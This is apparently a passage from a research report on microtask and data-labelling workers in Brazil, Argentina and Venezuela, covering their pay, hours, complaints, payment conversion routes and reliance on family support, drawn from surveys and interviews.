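The Brazilians in Bridi and Zanoni's survey earned more than those who answered the three-country questionnaire. The most common monthly income from microtask platforms was between half and one minimum wage, and 10% earned more than three minimum wages. On Microworkers, the average Brazilian respondent had made 44% of the minimum wage. (Bridi and Zanoni put the minimum wage at $257, but that is the value in July 2024, at least a year and a half after the survey, so it is safer to leave these incomes in minimum wages.)

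The form of payment probably explains much of the difference. Only 43% of Bridi and Zanoni's respondents were paid purely by the piece, while 24% were paid for fixed hours and 32% had a mixture of the two. Appen and TELUS offer projects with a digital contract that sets the weekly hours, the length of the project and an hourly rate. Workers on these projects know roughly what their hours and pay will be next week, unlike workers waiting for tasks on Microworkers.

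More than three quarters of these workers worked no more than four hours a day, though 52% worked six or seven days a week. Four hours a day for six days is 24 hours, or 55% of Brazil's standard 44-hour week. At those hours, someone who earned half the minimum wage made slightly less than the minimum hourly rate, and someone who earned the full minimum wage made nearly double that rate. This agrees with the earlier estimate that microtasks paid Brazilians a little more than the minimum wage per paid hour, but it is only a rough check because Bridi and Zanoni do not show pay and hours for the same people.

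Platform work was the only income of 34% of Bridi and Zanoni's respondents and the largest of several incomes for another 18%, so it was the main income of 52%. The three-country questionnaire also gives 34% for Brazil, but it is unclear whether this is the share with no other income or the share whose main income is data work. The two surveys agree almost exactly if it is the former, but if it is the latter, Bridi and Zanoni's respondents relied on platforms much more.

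### Health insurance and pensions

About 40% of the ILO's respondents had no health and social security coverage. SEGIB reports that 58% of women had health insurance, and more than half of the insured paid for it themselves. Others were covered through a partner, the state or an employer, which may have been outside the platforms, since 42% of the women also had a full-time job elsewhere. Only 29% of women had a pension plan, and about a quarter had unemployment insurance.

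SEGIB reports these figures only for freelancers and microtask workers combined. If microtask workers have less money to spare for private insurance, their coverage is probably worse.

### What workers like about the work

The ILO survey asked people for their main reasons for working on platforms and let them choose several. These were some of the answers:

| Reason | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
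| Prefer to work from home | 44.6% | 50.2% |
| Add to income from other work | 42.1% | 46.8% |
| Like the freedom | 35.3% | 44.0% |
| Gain knowledge and experience | 28.0% | 22.6% |
| Cannot find another job | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Pays better than other available jobs | 16.6% | 20.7% |
| Family responsibilities | 16.4% | 8.8% |

Only about a fifth chose platform work because it paid better than the alternatives. Far more chose it for where they could work and the freedom it gave them, which are real advantages even at $1 an hour. Nearly half of the women said their platform hours fitted "very well" with family commitments. Almost as many (46.9%) named economic insecurity, meaning too few tasks, unstable income and the fear of not getting paid, as a main risk of the work. The survey does not break down the reasons by type of platform, so freedom may have mattered more to designers than to data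 labellers.

Williams and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of pride, but it comes from respondents' written answers, and they publish no score for pride itself. Respondents' average score for whether family and friends respected their work was 3.95 out of 5. The methods section describes the scale in two incompatible ways, one of which makes a high score mean disagreement, but the written answers make it fairly clear that a high score meant agreement. One respondent's family, for example, allowed her to skip family events to work.

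Families often respected the work more when it brought in money. One worker's relatives did not fully understand the job but took it more seriously once it paid about as much as the worker's main job. Another worker paid the household's water and electricity bills with online earnings.

In the same survey, 73% agreed that the work had helped them achieve financial independence. The work paid less than $10 a day, so few can have meant that they could live on it alone. One person was pleased to be able to buy things for the first time without asking anyone for money. A housewife whose only income came from Toloka hoped that it would help her become independent "one day". Even $40 a month, which would not pay the rent, lets someone with no other money make more decisions for herself.

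Respondents were less happy about their isolation. Two thirds of the women and half of the men wanted contact with other workers, but only 22% used technology to get it. Some did not want contact, and one thought most of the others only cared about making quick money.

In Brazil, 60% of Bridi and Zanoni's respondents did not want a formal job, even though 52% had been unemployed when they turned to platforms. Most (72%) felt completely free to accept or refuse work. Yet respondents wanted pay for waiting time, a minimum monthly income and health insurance, much of which a formal job would provide. These preferences seem consistent enough if people disliked formal jobs because of the commute, the boss or the fixed hours, though Bridi and Zanoni call them perhaps contradictory.

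In the Brazilian sample, pride and contentment were not limited to the well-paid workers. Of those surveyed, 74% earned less than two minimum wages and 60% did not want a formal job, so at least 34% must have been in both groups. Two minimum wages is a generous limit for low pay, but these workers' platform earnings were still modest.

### Why the answers are more favourable than in the three-country questionnaire

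The mix of jobs explains part of the difference in income. Freelancers raise the ILO's figures, and hourly projects probably raise those of Bridi and Zanoni. The mix of jobs does not explain why workers on Toloka thought well of the work, since they did much the same kinds of task as workers on Microworkers.

The surveys' results depend partly on the questions asked. The published results of the three-country questionnaire focus on how much people earned and whether they could live on it, while Williams and colleagues asked whether the work had helped and whether relatives respected it. A student who lives with her parents and earns $30 a month can truthfully answer that the work has made her more independent and that it is not her main income. People also judge a job against their alternatives, so someone who has been unemployed for a year may be glad of work that a salaried engineer would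 find insulting.

The surveys also differ in how committed their respondents probably were. The three-country questionnaire included people who had barely started, among them many Argentines who had earned close to nothing. Bridi and Zanoni found respondents through WhatsApp groups about the work and through LinkedIn profiles that gave Appen as the current company. People who list Appen this way presumably think of it as a real job. Someone who tried three tasks, earned 20 cents and left would be unlikely to list it or to stay in a WhatsApp group about it. This way of finding respondents therefore favoured people for whom the work was going reasonably well.

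This effect is probably weaker in the other two surveys, which recruited on the platforms, though they also missed people who had already quit. None of the three research teams followed workers over time, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Workers who stayed on the platforms still had complaints. In Bridi and Zanoni's survey, 70% reported at least one problem. The most common was that they could not see how platforms distributed tasks, followed by the lack of an effective way to get problems solved. About half strongly feared that a platform would exclude them arbitrarily, and 14% had no such fear.

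## Complaints about tasks, timing and rejected work in Brazil and Argentina

Brazilian data workers complain that tasks are repetitive, that new ones often appear at night, and that platforms reject work or remove workers without giving a reason. They also object to violent and sexual material, isolation and the cost of getting paid. Researchers have counted how many people work at night, get no reason for a rejection, use discussion groups or consider their pay unfair. The other complaints come from interviews and messages in online groups, so nobody knows how common they are. Researchers have published very little on complaints by Argentine platform workers.

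### How researchers collected the complaints

Most of the Brazilian evidence comes from the team that ran the Brazilian part of the three-country questionnaire. *Ideologia gerencialista e plataformas de treinamentos de dados para Inteligência Artificial (IA)* ("Managerial ideology and data-training platforms for AI"; Viana Braz, Mendes and Ferreira, 2022) draws on messages in 22 WhatsApp and Facebook groups, which the researchers read every day from May 2020 to July 2021. They also interviewed 15 group members, ten women and five men, for about an hour each. Eight of the 15 had no income except from platforms. The later questionnaire also asked its 477 respondents about rejected tasks and working times.

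*Microwork in Brazil*, by Viana Braz and colleagues, combines interviews with a questionnaire, but the two cover different kinds of work. The interviewees had worked on longer projects on platforms such as Appen, OneForma and Lionbridge (now TELUS), which require people to take tests and sign a confidentiality agreement. The questionnaire went to people doing separate tasks on Microworkers, so the interviews don't necessarily explain its percentages.

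The interviewees' pseudonyms also differ between the two publications. The woman called Clara in the 2022 article is called Claudia in the 2023 report, so readers can easily mistake one person's story for two.

Two other teams did earlier, smaller studies. For *The Brazilian Workers in Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2020), Moreschi, Pereira and Cozman posted a 72-question survey on Mechanical Turk in June 2019 and shared it in a WhatsApp group for Brazilians who worked there. They received 149 responses and observed the group for six months. More than half of the respondents had used the platform for less than two months.

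For *O chão de fábrica (brasileiro) da inteligência artificial* ("The (Brazilian) factory floor of artificial intelligence"), Grohmann and Araújo (2021) studied workers on Appen and Lionbridge between February and April 2020. They followed two Facebook groups with about 4,000 and 1,000 members, interviewed 16 workers and had another 15 fill in a questionnaire.

All three teams recruited through workers' groups, where people go to ask for help and to complain. This probably brings in more people with problems, but it also favours people committed to the work, as in Bridi and Zanoni's survey. It is therefore hard to tell whether the interviewees were more or less satisfied than other workers.

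### Repetitive tasks against the clock

One interviewee in the 2022 article had up to three minutes to rate each advert before the task closed. Another described a quota of 90 tasks an hour, or one every 40 seconds. Workers who missed it got an email and were then sent on a course or dropped from the project. To keep up, she saved her answers in a file and reused them when the same advert came up, and she did some of the work "on automatic".

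Transcription was also tiring. The same woman had to transcribe recordings full of shouting and enter a code for every cough and sneeze, and by evening she could not bear to hear her own voice. Another interviewee transcribed an entire church service with a very loud pastor and said that such jobs always gave him a headache the next day.

*Microwork in Brazil* describes a task in which workers photographed dog and cat faeces around their homes. They knew the photographs were for training robot vacuum cleaners to avoid faeces. One woman spent two days moving her dog's faeces from place to place and took more than 250 photographs, for a few cents each. At 5 cents a photograph, she would have made about $12.50.

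Most of the 15 interviewees got little sense of purpose from their work. Viana Braz and colleagues found that a sense of responsibility or of doing something exclusive mattered much to only two of them. One checked whether news stories were reliable and objected to the term "microwork" because she thought the job was important. The other was proud of improving Google's search results.

Workers on Mechanical Turk were more positive. When Moreschi and colleagues asked how responsible they felt for the way AI works today, more than half chose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale. One said it was cool to know that machines were getting smarter because of him, if only by a tiny amount. The two studies do not contradict each other, because a person can believe they are helping to improve AI and still be bored by drawing boxes.

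Some workers liked undemanding tasks. A dentistry student told Grohmann and Araújo that she could do them in front of the television, switch off her brain and still earn money. None of these studies gives the share of workers who find the tasks too repetitive, so it is unclear whether she is unusual.

### Tasks that arrive at night

Among the questionnaire respondents, 27.9% worked between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. and 9.4% between 1 and 5 a.m. Some may have worked in both periods, so adding the two shares could count them twice.

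Interviewees complained that new tasks appeared according to the time in the richer countries where most platforms are based. Clara recalled a period when she had no tasks unless she got up at 3 or 4 a.m. Someone she knew did this and became very ill. Viana Braz and colleagues cautiously suggest that the timing of new tasks may explain why so many respondents worked at night.

Clients' office hours do not fit this explanation well. These are the hours in São Paulo that correspond to a working day of 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. elsewhere in January, the month of the questionnaire:

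| Client's location | Working day in São Paulo time |
|---|---|
| Germany | 5 a.m. to 1 p.m. |
| New York | 11 a.m. to 7 p.m. |
| California | 2 p.m. to 10 p.m. |

None of these overlaps with the hours between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Tasks that arrive then could come from Asia, or a platform could release them automatically at midnight in California, which is 4 or 5 a.m. in São Paulo, depending on the season. That would fit Clara's account better than office hours do, but the studies do not report when platforms release tasks.

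Many people probably worked late because they were busy during the day. The 2022 article opens with a single mother studying for a master's degree. She spent the day in a laboratory, collected her daughter at 5:30 p.m., cooked, helped with homework and started transcribing at about 9 p.m. She stopped between midnight and 1 a.m. Previously, she had worked until 3 a.m. and at weekends, and ended up in hospital with gastritis. Her evenings would have been much the same even if tasks had been available all day.

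Task release times are a more likely explanation for the 9.4% who worked after 1 a.m., because few people would choose 3 a.m. to fit around a job. Tubaro and colleagues link the time zones to the "more than one fourth" of respondents who started work in the early morning. That figure appears to be the 27.9% who worked between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m., which most people would call late evening.

An unpredictable supply of tasks limits workers' freedom to choose their hours, even when they don't work at night. One interviewee said she could work only at certain times of day and lost income if there were no tasks then. A respondent on Mechanical Turk could no longer relax for fear of missing a good task during the night, and had taken medicine to rest.

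### Rejected work and disputed hours

Of the questionnaire respondents who had tasks rejected, 67.6% said they received no feedback or justification. Viana Braz and colleagues do not state how many people had a task rejected, so the share of all 477 respondents with this complaint is unknown.

On open marketplaces such as Microworkers and Mechanical Turk, the client who posts a task also writes the instructions and judges the work. The time needed to explain why a 3-cent task was rejected would probably cost the client more than the task itself. But without an explanation, a worker cannot tell whether she made a mistake, an automatic check marked a correct answer wrong, or the client did not want to pay. If she did make a mistake, she may repeat it on the next hundred photographs.

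Platforms such as Appen required workers on hourly projects to report how long they had worked, and workers told Grohmann and Araújo that platforms then disputed the figures. The dentistry student said it was very hard to prove she had worked the hours, so she sometimes kept quiet for fear of getting nothing. In a Facebook group, a man said a colleague had sent several screenshots as proof, but the platform never accepted them and later removed the colleague from the project.

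Workers also lost paid time to software faults. A law student had to assess 30 adverts in an app that sometimes showed only 15, and Appen would not always accept her screenshots of the problem. Another woman could not rate adverts for days because of a fault, and was then told by email that she had not met the project's weekly requirements. A fellow worker dealt with the problem by deleting the Facebook app from his phone every day and installing a different version. Workers had to find such fixes themselves because the platforms' manuals did not include them.

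Workers also spent unpaid time on qualification tests. A man who had worked on Appen and Lionbridge for ten years told the 2022 interviewers that he used to be able to start projects right away, but each one now had its own test. He could spend two hours signing up for a project that lasted less than an hour. At $3.50 an hour, the lowest rate he mentioned, one paid hour and two unpaid ones average $1.17 an hour. Passing a test did not guarantee work. Some people heard back within days, while others said they had waited more than a year and a half.

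Platforms have reason to suspect some workers. The law student told Grohmann and Araújo that she would try a project for German speakers although she spoke no German. Others used Google Translate to take English-language tests, and members of the Facebook groups argued about whether this was acceptable. One warned that people who relied on it would not get their contracts renewed, and another called this an urban legend. Some rejections are therefore probably deserved. The complaint about missing explanations still holds, because honest workers need to know what they did wrong and platforms can tell dishonest ones that they were caught.

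### Removal from a project

Clara suddenly lost her place on a project in the middle of the pandemic. She sent several emails and got no answer. She had a severe crisis and went to a psychiatrist, who prescribed medication. She also consulted a lawyer, who told her that suing would be difficult because she had agreed to all the platform's terms.

Those terms heavily favour the platforms. Viana Braz and colleagues obtained Appen's terms of service from a worker, which require workers to pursue any dispute individually and give up the right to bring a collective claim. A lawyer would cost a single worker far more than she could hope to recover, whereas a thousand workers could share the cost.

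Workers who want an explanation have to open a support ticket. One interviewee said that support did not really exist, because the replies were automated and often had nothing to do with the problem. He felt powerless and angry. OneForma gives workers trophies and badges, including one called "Jeff BezOneFormer" for earning more than $1,000.

Some workers responded to unexplained blocks by opening new accounts in the names of friends or relatives. In *Platform scams*, Grohmann, Pereira and colleagues (2022) study three cases: false identities on Mechanical Turk, Uber drivers and click farms. They argue that dishonesty and uncertainty are built into the way platforms manage people, and that workers respond with deception. In a blog post about the article, co-authors Guerra and Pereira point out that platforms can change the rules overnight or ban people with little explanation.

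Workers do seem to have little defence against this, but "scam" covers two different accusations. A platform that promises pay and then withholds it is dishonest, while one that bans someone without explanation may have made a mistake or correctly detected a false account. These cases look the same from the outside. False accounts also give platforms a reason to ban more people, some of them honest.

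None of these studies counts how many workers platforms have removed. About half of Bridi and Zanoni's respondents strongly feared arbitrary exclusion, but fear can be widespread even if removals are rare.

### Violent and sexual material

Some projects involve checking adverts, images or videos for violence and pornography. One interviewee in the 2022 article reviewed adverts for Facebook that could contain blood, abuse or weapons. He had to finish within an hour, was paid only for that hour, and was told not to start if he could not finish in time. He thought workers needed psychological support and said a woman he knew had needed treatment. Another worker had watched many deaths, including suicides, and was disgusted by what people were capable of.

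Workers can choose whether to accept such projects, and the man who had watched the deaths said he could skip a video without penalty. But the work often paid better than other tasks, which makes it harder for someone who needs the money to refuse. A woman who rated pornographic images called it a necessary evil. Mechanical Turk workers told Moreschi and colleagues that this kind of work did not pay more. One of them had seen images of clearly underage people with guns and felt bad for weeks.

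None of the interviewees described receiving psychological support from the platforms. OneForma's confidentiality agreement states that workers may come across adult content and requires them to waive all claims arising from it. Workers rarely discussed these tasks, even in their own WhatsApp and Facebook groups, so most dealt with the experience alone. The man who reviewed Facebook adverts said he did the task quickly and then kept busy with other things.

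This is perhaps the most serious complaint, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of people. Viana Braz and colleagues acknowledge having no conclusive data on the effects on mental health. Their interviews are good evidence that some workers were distressed and had nobody to turn to. Researchers would have to follow a larger group over time to find out how many suffer lasting harm.

### Working alone

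Only 22% of the questionnaire respondents took part in discussion groups on WhatsApp, Telegram or Facebook. Of these, 45.4%, or about a tenth of all respondents, said they did so to talk to other online workers. Others wanted information about tasks or a place to complain. Tubaro and colleagues add that most group members were passive, and that having so little contact with people who spoke the same language made workers' tiredness worse.

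The 22% is the share of people who used groups, so it doesn't measure loneliness. Some workers may not know the groups exist, and others don't want them. One interviewee said she rarely wrote in groups because the others talked too much. The evidence of loneliness comes from the interviews. A woman who rated adverts said her eight hours at the computer were "just me and me". She thought a person doing an ordinary job from home could at least send an email about the day's work and get a reply.

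Platforms do little to bring workers together and sometimes discourage contact between them. OneForma forbids public mention of its projects, and a worker in *Microwork in Brazil* said that WhatsApp groups broke her platform's rules. Mechanical Turk gave workers no way to contact one another. One Brazilian worker there concluded that Amazon isolated them on purpose, because a person alone had no power to complain about the pay, but he was guessing at Amazon's motives.

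The Brazilians there built their own network instead. Members of their WhatsApp group sent about 1,500 messages a day, including tips on good tasks, advice on rejections, and many jokes. About 22% of the stickers they posted expressed stress or indignation.

Viana Braz and colleagues argue that complaints seldom turn into collective action because platforms use the language of enterprise and self-improvement, and workers come to see problems with the work as personal failings. Some interviewees talked this way. A lawyer who did data work said people should stop complaining and work on their emotional intelligence, and a man suggested coaching to help workers move on to something better.

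Others were not persuaded. One woman gave the platform zeros in its satisfaction survey and called it abusive. Workers also had practical reasons to keep quiet. A platform could drop them at any time, they had signed away the right to bring collective claims, and they could lose the rest of their pay if they disputed their hours. This would be enough to discourage protest even among people who blamed the platform for everything.

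### Unfair pay and the cost of collecting it

Moreschi and colleagues asked their 149 respondents whether Mechanical Turk paid fairly, and 54.4% said no. The question offered only two answers, and with a sample this small the result is close to an even split. The same percentage thought it was fair that only Amazon's own terms, and no laws, regulated the platform, so at least 8.8% must have considered the pay unfair but the absence of regulation fair.

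Nearly everyone in the WhatsApp group agreed on a different grievance. In 2019, Amazon would not transfer Brazilians' earnings to a bank account. It paid them in credit for its American website, where shipping and import taxes made most purchases impractical. Workers found a way round this:

1. They used the credit to buy gift card codes, often for PlayStation.
2. They sold the codes at a discount on a gaming marketplace. A $10 card fetched about $8.50, and often less.
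3. They received the money through PayPal, which cost another 8%.

Workers kept about $7.82 of every $10, before any loss in converting it to reais. The method was also unreliable because the marketplace sometimes blocked sellers. An earlier scheme, which turned Amazon purchases into bitcoin, ended after a few weeks when everyone who had used it was blocked. Group members emailed Amazon almost every day to ask for bank transfers but had received no answer by the time the study ended.

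Appen and Lionbridge paid in money, which was easier to collect. The dentistry student whom Grohmann and Araújo interviewed said Appen paid through Payoneer, which charged $3 per withdrawal. She let her balance build up when she had no bills to pay, because the fee was 10% of a $30 withdrawal but only 2% of a $150 one. For Lionbridge she used a service that took 3.5%, because a Brazilian bank could charge up to $25.

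### Argentina: clients' categories and annotators' judgement

Tubaro and colleagues knew of little research on data work in Argentina before their own study. They cite Miceli and colleagues (2020) and Miceli and Posada (2022), who observed the Argentine organisation that employs disadvantaged people to label data for foreign clients. According to Tubaro and colleagues' summary, the workers had to apply the clients' categories and criteria and could hardly use their own judgement, even when their feedback would have improved the data.

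Suppose a client wants everyone in a set of street photographs labelled as either a pedestrian or a cyclist. An annotator finds a man pushing a bicycle and thinks he belongs in a third category. If the instructions allow only two, she has to choose one, and a driver-assistance system then learns from a label she doubts.

These workers were managed office staff, so the studies cannot show how Argentines on Microworkers feel about rejections or withdrawals. But the studies suggest that having a manager nearby is not enough to give annotators a say in the categories. Platform workers, who often do not know who the client is, presumably have even less influence. The findings are based on researchers' observations, not a count of how many workers minded.

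The three-country questionnaire study mostly uses its 15 interviews with Argentine platform workers to explain why people wanted dollars and how they exchanged them. Trouble getting paid and the shortage of tasks could well be complaints, but the study has no list of Argentine grievances like the one for Brazil.

The Argentine survey may already contain some of the missing figures. Since the two questionnaires were almost the same, its 220 respondents probably also answered the questions about rejections and working times. Their answers on night work would be especially useful. Buenos Aires and São Paulo keep the same time, so tasks that arrive at 4 a.m. in one city arrive at the same hour in the other. The Argentine sample had far fewer women and more students than the Brazilian one, so a comparison could help separate the effect of the platforms' schedules from that of jobs, studies and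 children.

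## Interviews in Venezuela on getting paid and sharing the work

Venezuelan data workers have told researchers much more than Argentines have about how they collect their pay and who helps them earn it. Much of this evidence comes from 38 interviews by Julián Posada, a Colombian sociologist at Yale University. He used the same interviews in articles published in 2022 and 2024 and in the book *Platform Extractivism* (October 2026), so these publications are not independent evidence.

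### Who Posada interviewed

Posada told Hendrix in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026) that he chose Venezuela after a colleague noticed unexpectedly heavy web traffic from there to data-work platforms. He had funding for fieldwork in Latin America, but the pandemic forced him to work online. He interviewed people in Spanish between February and August 2021, and in November 2022 he went back to four who knew the digital currency market well.

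The interviewees worked on three platforms, which Posada calls Tasksource, Workerhub and Clickrating to protect their identities. Tasksource mostly offered image labelling for self-driving vehicles, Workerhub offered a mix of image, video and text tasks, and workers on Clickrating checked search results. Only selected AI developers could post tasks on these platforms, so he could not distribute a questionnaire as a paid task the way Tubaro and colleagues did on Microworkers.

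For *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* (2022), Posada posted a call for participants in 11 online workers' groups and then asked interviewees to introduce him to colleagues. Most interviewees were Venezuelans living in Venezuela, and two had migrated to Colombia.

These interviews cannot show how common a problem is. They also probably exaggerate the importance of online groups, because Posada found most of the interviewees there. Only 22% of respondents to the Brazilian questionnaire took part in such groups. Still, the largest groups he found had around 12,000 members, so they mattered to many people.

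### From the platform to the shop

The platforms paid in dollars or digital currency, while many Venezuelan shops accepted only bolívares. Posada (2024), in *Deeply Embedded Wages*, follows the money between the two. It typically took this route:

1. The platform adds the pay to the worker's balance. Some platforms pay out only above a minimum, which on the platform Hive was $5 a week. Workers whom a platform expels lose whatever they have earned but not yet received.
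2. The platform sends the money to PayPal or to Airtm, a Mexican payment service. Airtm holds it in its own currency, AirUSD, which follows the dollar but exists only inside Airtm. To get the money out, the worker has to sell the AirUSD to another user, who pays through some other channel.
3. Many workers move the money to another online wallet, such as Binance or Uphold, which charges less for transfers and can also hold cryptocurrency.
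4. A local broker buys the digital money and transfers bolívares to the worker's bank account.
5. The worker spends the bolívares as quickly as possible.

Workers hurried because shops raised their prices whenever the parallel dollar rate rose. Several Instagram accounts published the rate at 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., and workers checked them before exchanging money. Katherine, a worker from Miranda state, said a dollar might cost 2,800 bolívares at nine and 3,000 by one. At those rates, bolívares lost 6.7% of their dollar value within four hours. She was probably leaving off three zeros, since another worker quoted a rate of three million nine days later.

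In 2021, Airtm charged a commission of 1.25%. PayPal charged Venezuelans 0.89% to transfer money, but more than 5% on a transaction of $100. Posada does not explain why the percentage rose with the amount, when fixed charges normally make it higher for small transfers.

A worker with $20 on Airtm would have $19.75 after the 25-cent commission. Posada gives no rate for the Venezuelan brokers, but if they took the 6% to 9% that money changers took in Argentina, the worker would receive bolívares worth $17.97 to $18.57. After four hours on a morning like Katherine's, they would be worth $16.77 to $17.33. The delay could therefore cost the worker about as much as the broker's cut, and about five times as much as Airtm's commission.

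Transfer fees were a serious loss for people with so little. In an essay for Bot Populi, Posada describes Camila, who earned $10 to $20 a week by labelling data. Enrique, who lived with his wife, mother and aunt, told Posada that a household needed about $50 a week for food alone. His wife's monthly salary of seven million bolívares was worth about $2.33, enough for two bags of maize flour. Platform pay was many times higher, but a worker like Camila could not have fed Enrique's household even if transfers had been free.

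Workers also spent time moving their money, since they had to learn how each service worked, compare rates and find a broker. Studies of hourly pay usually count time spent looking for tasks but not time spent collecting the money, so their figures may be too high for Venezuela.

### Identity checks, savings and fraud

Workers had to prove their identity before they could use these services freely. Airtm compared a selfie with the worker's identity card using facial recognition, which tends to be less accurate for people with darker skin. Roberto, a Black worker on Tasksource, waited a month for approval while moderators threatened to close unverified accounts, and he feared he would, in effect, lose his job.

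Some people used someone else's identity instead. Andrés had no passport, so he received his pay through a wallet in his cousin's name. The cousin worked in healthcare and had received a pandemic subsidy through Airtm, which later helped Andrés open an account there too. The arrangement let him get paid, but the money legally belonged to his cousin until the cousin passed it on.

The digital wallets did have an advantage over the banks, because money in them did not lose value as quickly. Javier, who worked on Workerhub, said his family's only savings were on Airtm or in dollar bills. They kept a bank account in bolívares just for the debit card. Eduardo, a Clickrating worker, put $50, about half a month's earnings, mostly into Bitcoin. The investment doubled and then fell in 2021 after a series of tweets by Elon Musk.

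It is unclear how many workers could save like this. The 2024 article presents saving and investing as a main benefit of digital pay, but the 2022 article, based on the same interviews, reports that workers rarely had savings. In the three-country questionnaire, 24% of Venezuelans put earnings into savings. Posada's 2022 description is therefore probably closer to most workers' situation, and Eduardo was better off than many.

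Interviewees worried a lot about fraud. A worker who sends digital money to a broker has to trust that the bolívares will arrive, and can expect little help from the police if they don't. Some groups for Clickrating workers therefore charged $3 to $5 a month and admitted only people who supplied identity documents, a home address and references. The administrators checked these details against the electoral register and admitted currency traders only if they had a good reputation.

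Eduardo said a colleague had paid $100 for ten Clickrating accounts and not received them. Everyone assumed it was a scam. The group's administrators traced the seller, who had lost electricity, and the buyer got the money back. Elsewhere, a bank or a court might have handled the dispute.

The protection was expensive for people on these incomes. The fee of $3 to $5 was 3% to 5% of the roughly $100 Eduardo earned in a month, and several times Airtm's commission. Members also had to give strangers their addresses. Eduardo had heard stories of criminals forcing data workers to pay for their safety. Posada could not confirm these stories, but if they were true, a list of online workers' addresses would have been very useful to the criminals.

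### Who else does the work

None of the interviewees lived alone. In most cases, platform pay was the largest part or all of the household's income. In the questionnaire, three quarters of Venezuelans likewise called data work their main income. Relatives often shared computers and accounts as well as the money, so a survey respondent may report what several people earned.

Relatives who did no data work also made it possible by taking on housework, and most of them were women. Wilmar's mother-in-law looked after the house from Monday to Friday, cooked every meal and bathed the children. Eduardo did the food shopping on days off and sometimes made lunch, while his wife, mother and aunt did most of the cooking, cleaning and laundry.

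Some women data workers also relied on other women. Olivia, a petroleum engineer whom the state oil company had laid off, lived with an aunt who did nearly all the housework. Olivia had moved in with a bad case of malaria, which took six months to treat. At her father's house, she had been expected to run the home because she was the eldest daughter. Only two interviewees had health insurance, so most relied mainly on relatives like this aunt if they fell ill.

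The division of housework also affected who could earn more. *Research Ethics in the Age of Digital Platforms* reports that full-time microtask workers in Venezuela could make $150 to $200 a month, two to three times the $70 average in the questionnaire. Men did most of the work there, and women tended to do the simpler tasks. A full-time schedule is much easier to keep when someone else does the housework. Tubaro and colleagues likewise expect people with little spare time, typically women with care duties, to fall behind as the work demands more skills.

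Work at home could also disturb the rest of the family. Alcides avoided sorting pornographic images because there were younger siblings in the house. Others in the family who did such work had to hide their computers from the children.

Neighbours mostly helped with public services. Interviewees did not pay directly for water or electricity, but both could fail for days. Lucas's neighbours chose one person to run a pump every morning and fill the wells on each block. Angélica could not afford $20 for a truck to take away the rubbish. She had a son with asthma, so she let it pile up in the yard rather than burn it, and it attracted snakes, scorpions and rats.

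### Which costs would an employer have paid?

Posada argues that data work in Venezuela depends on this unpaid support, and that workers and their communities bear risks and costs that the platforms avoid. The argument is stronger for some of these costs than for others.

The platforms left workers, their relatives and the state to cover costs that an employer would normally bear, including a computer, training, a place to work and pay for at least some of the time spent waiting. These costs also included sick pay or health insurance, to which many labour laws require employers to contribute. Many workers used Canaima laptops, which the Venezuelan government had once given to schoolchildren and teachers. The government also subsidised their electricity and internet access, while the platforms paid no taxes in the country.

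It is less convincing to hold the platforms responsible for the cooking or the water pump. Somebody has to cook for employees with good contracts too, and Lucas's neighbours would have needed water even if nobody on the street had labelled an image. Posada acknowledges that much of this support is not specific to data work. But the platforms benefited from it, because it let people accept pay that would not have supported them living alone.

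Online groups did some of an employer's work by explaining tasks. Instructions were usually in English, which most interviewees did not know well, so members wrote guides in Spanish. The platforms mixed in images that the client had already labelled, and the software banned workers from a task if their answers did not match the client's, so a worker who misunderstood the instructions could be banned before finding out why.

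*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), by Miceli and Posada, reproduces part of one such guide, for a task called "No Hatred". The guide's author gives tips on avoiding a ban, warns that the task appears only on accounts that have already received a payment, and tells readers that they will still have to learn by doing the task. An employee would expect to get such advice from a supervisor during paid hours.

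### A family on Hive and Remotasks

The first chapter of Posada's book, excerpted in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), opens with a couple, María and Rogelio, and their children, who had moved to Bogotá. María worked in a nail salon there and Rogelio sold goods in the street, but both lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. They also feared that the government would take their house in Venezuela, so they went back.

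A friend told them about Hive and Remotasks. Their 13-year-old son tried first, using an old Canaima laptop to label cars, signs and buildings on Hive. He eventually earned 18 cents. Rogelio then made just over $2 on his first day and moved it to PayPal to check the money was real.

Soon the whole family was working. They learned from YouTube videos and divided the tasks. The children labelled roads, María labelled supermarket products and Rogelio labelled objects in warehouses. The best-paid task, called "Beast Mode", involved marking objects in film of people's flats, shot from floor level. The most the family ever earned in a day was $20, in December 2020.

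By early 2021, "Beast Mode" had gone and Remotasks had ended its hourly pay programme. Hive still had other tasks, but they paid much less. When Posada spoke to the family that summer, it was earning less than the $5 a week needed for a payout from Hive. That was less than a quarter of what it had earned on that one day in December. The family was grateful for what it had earned but had to look for another income.

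The two published accounts of the family give different impressions of how much the children worked. The excerpt says they were particularly involved because their schools had closed. In the 2022 article, María says that she and Rogelio worked "full time" and the children only filled in while their parents cooked or rested. Perhaps both were true at different times. Either way, a 13-year-old could label data for a commercial AI system from home, and a client could not have told from the finished images.

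Posada writes that the family's story is not exceptional. The fall in pay was probably common, since other interviewees described it too. But 38 interviews cannot show how often children did the work, and a $20 day was unusual even for this family.

### Coping, adapting and resisting

Posada emphasises what platforms take from workers. *Uninvited Protagonists* (Torres Cierpe and Tubaro, 2025), by researchers from the team behind the three-country questionnaire, focuses more on how workers respond. It combines survey data with interviews of Spanish-speaking workers, mainly in Venezuela, and sorts their responses into resilience, reworking and, less often, resistance. Broadly, resilience means getting by under existing conditions, reworking means bending them in one's favour, and resistance means openly challenging them.

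Posada's interviews include examples of each category. María's family was resilient when its members took turns working to keep two computers in use. Clickrating workers reworked the rules when they bought extra accounts or used bots that sent them a link as soon as a task appeared. In another example, from Tubaro and colleagues, some Venezuelans used virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a computer's location, to pose as residents of neighbouring countries and reach tasks that supposedly paid better. Most platforms forbid this.

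Torres Cierpe and Tubaro find that workers got support from close local contacts, looser online contacts, and relationships that mixed the two. Torres, in *Venezuelan microworkers in the shadows of production and the public sphere*, reports that 41% of Venezuelan questionnaire respondents had heard about the work from someone they knew, compared with 18% in Latin America as a whole. A Facebook group for Venezuelans on Microworkers, founded in 2019, had 3,632 members by 2023.

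The founder of one such group was 18 and wanted to give and receive help, according to *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*. Members explained tasks to one another and chatted while they waited for work. Torres found a lot of solidarity in the Microworkers group, but no discussion of working conditions or forming a union.

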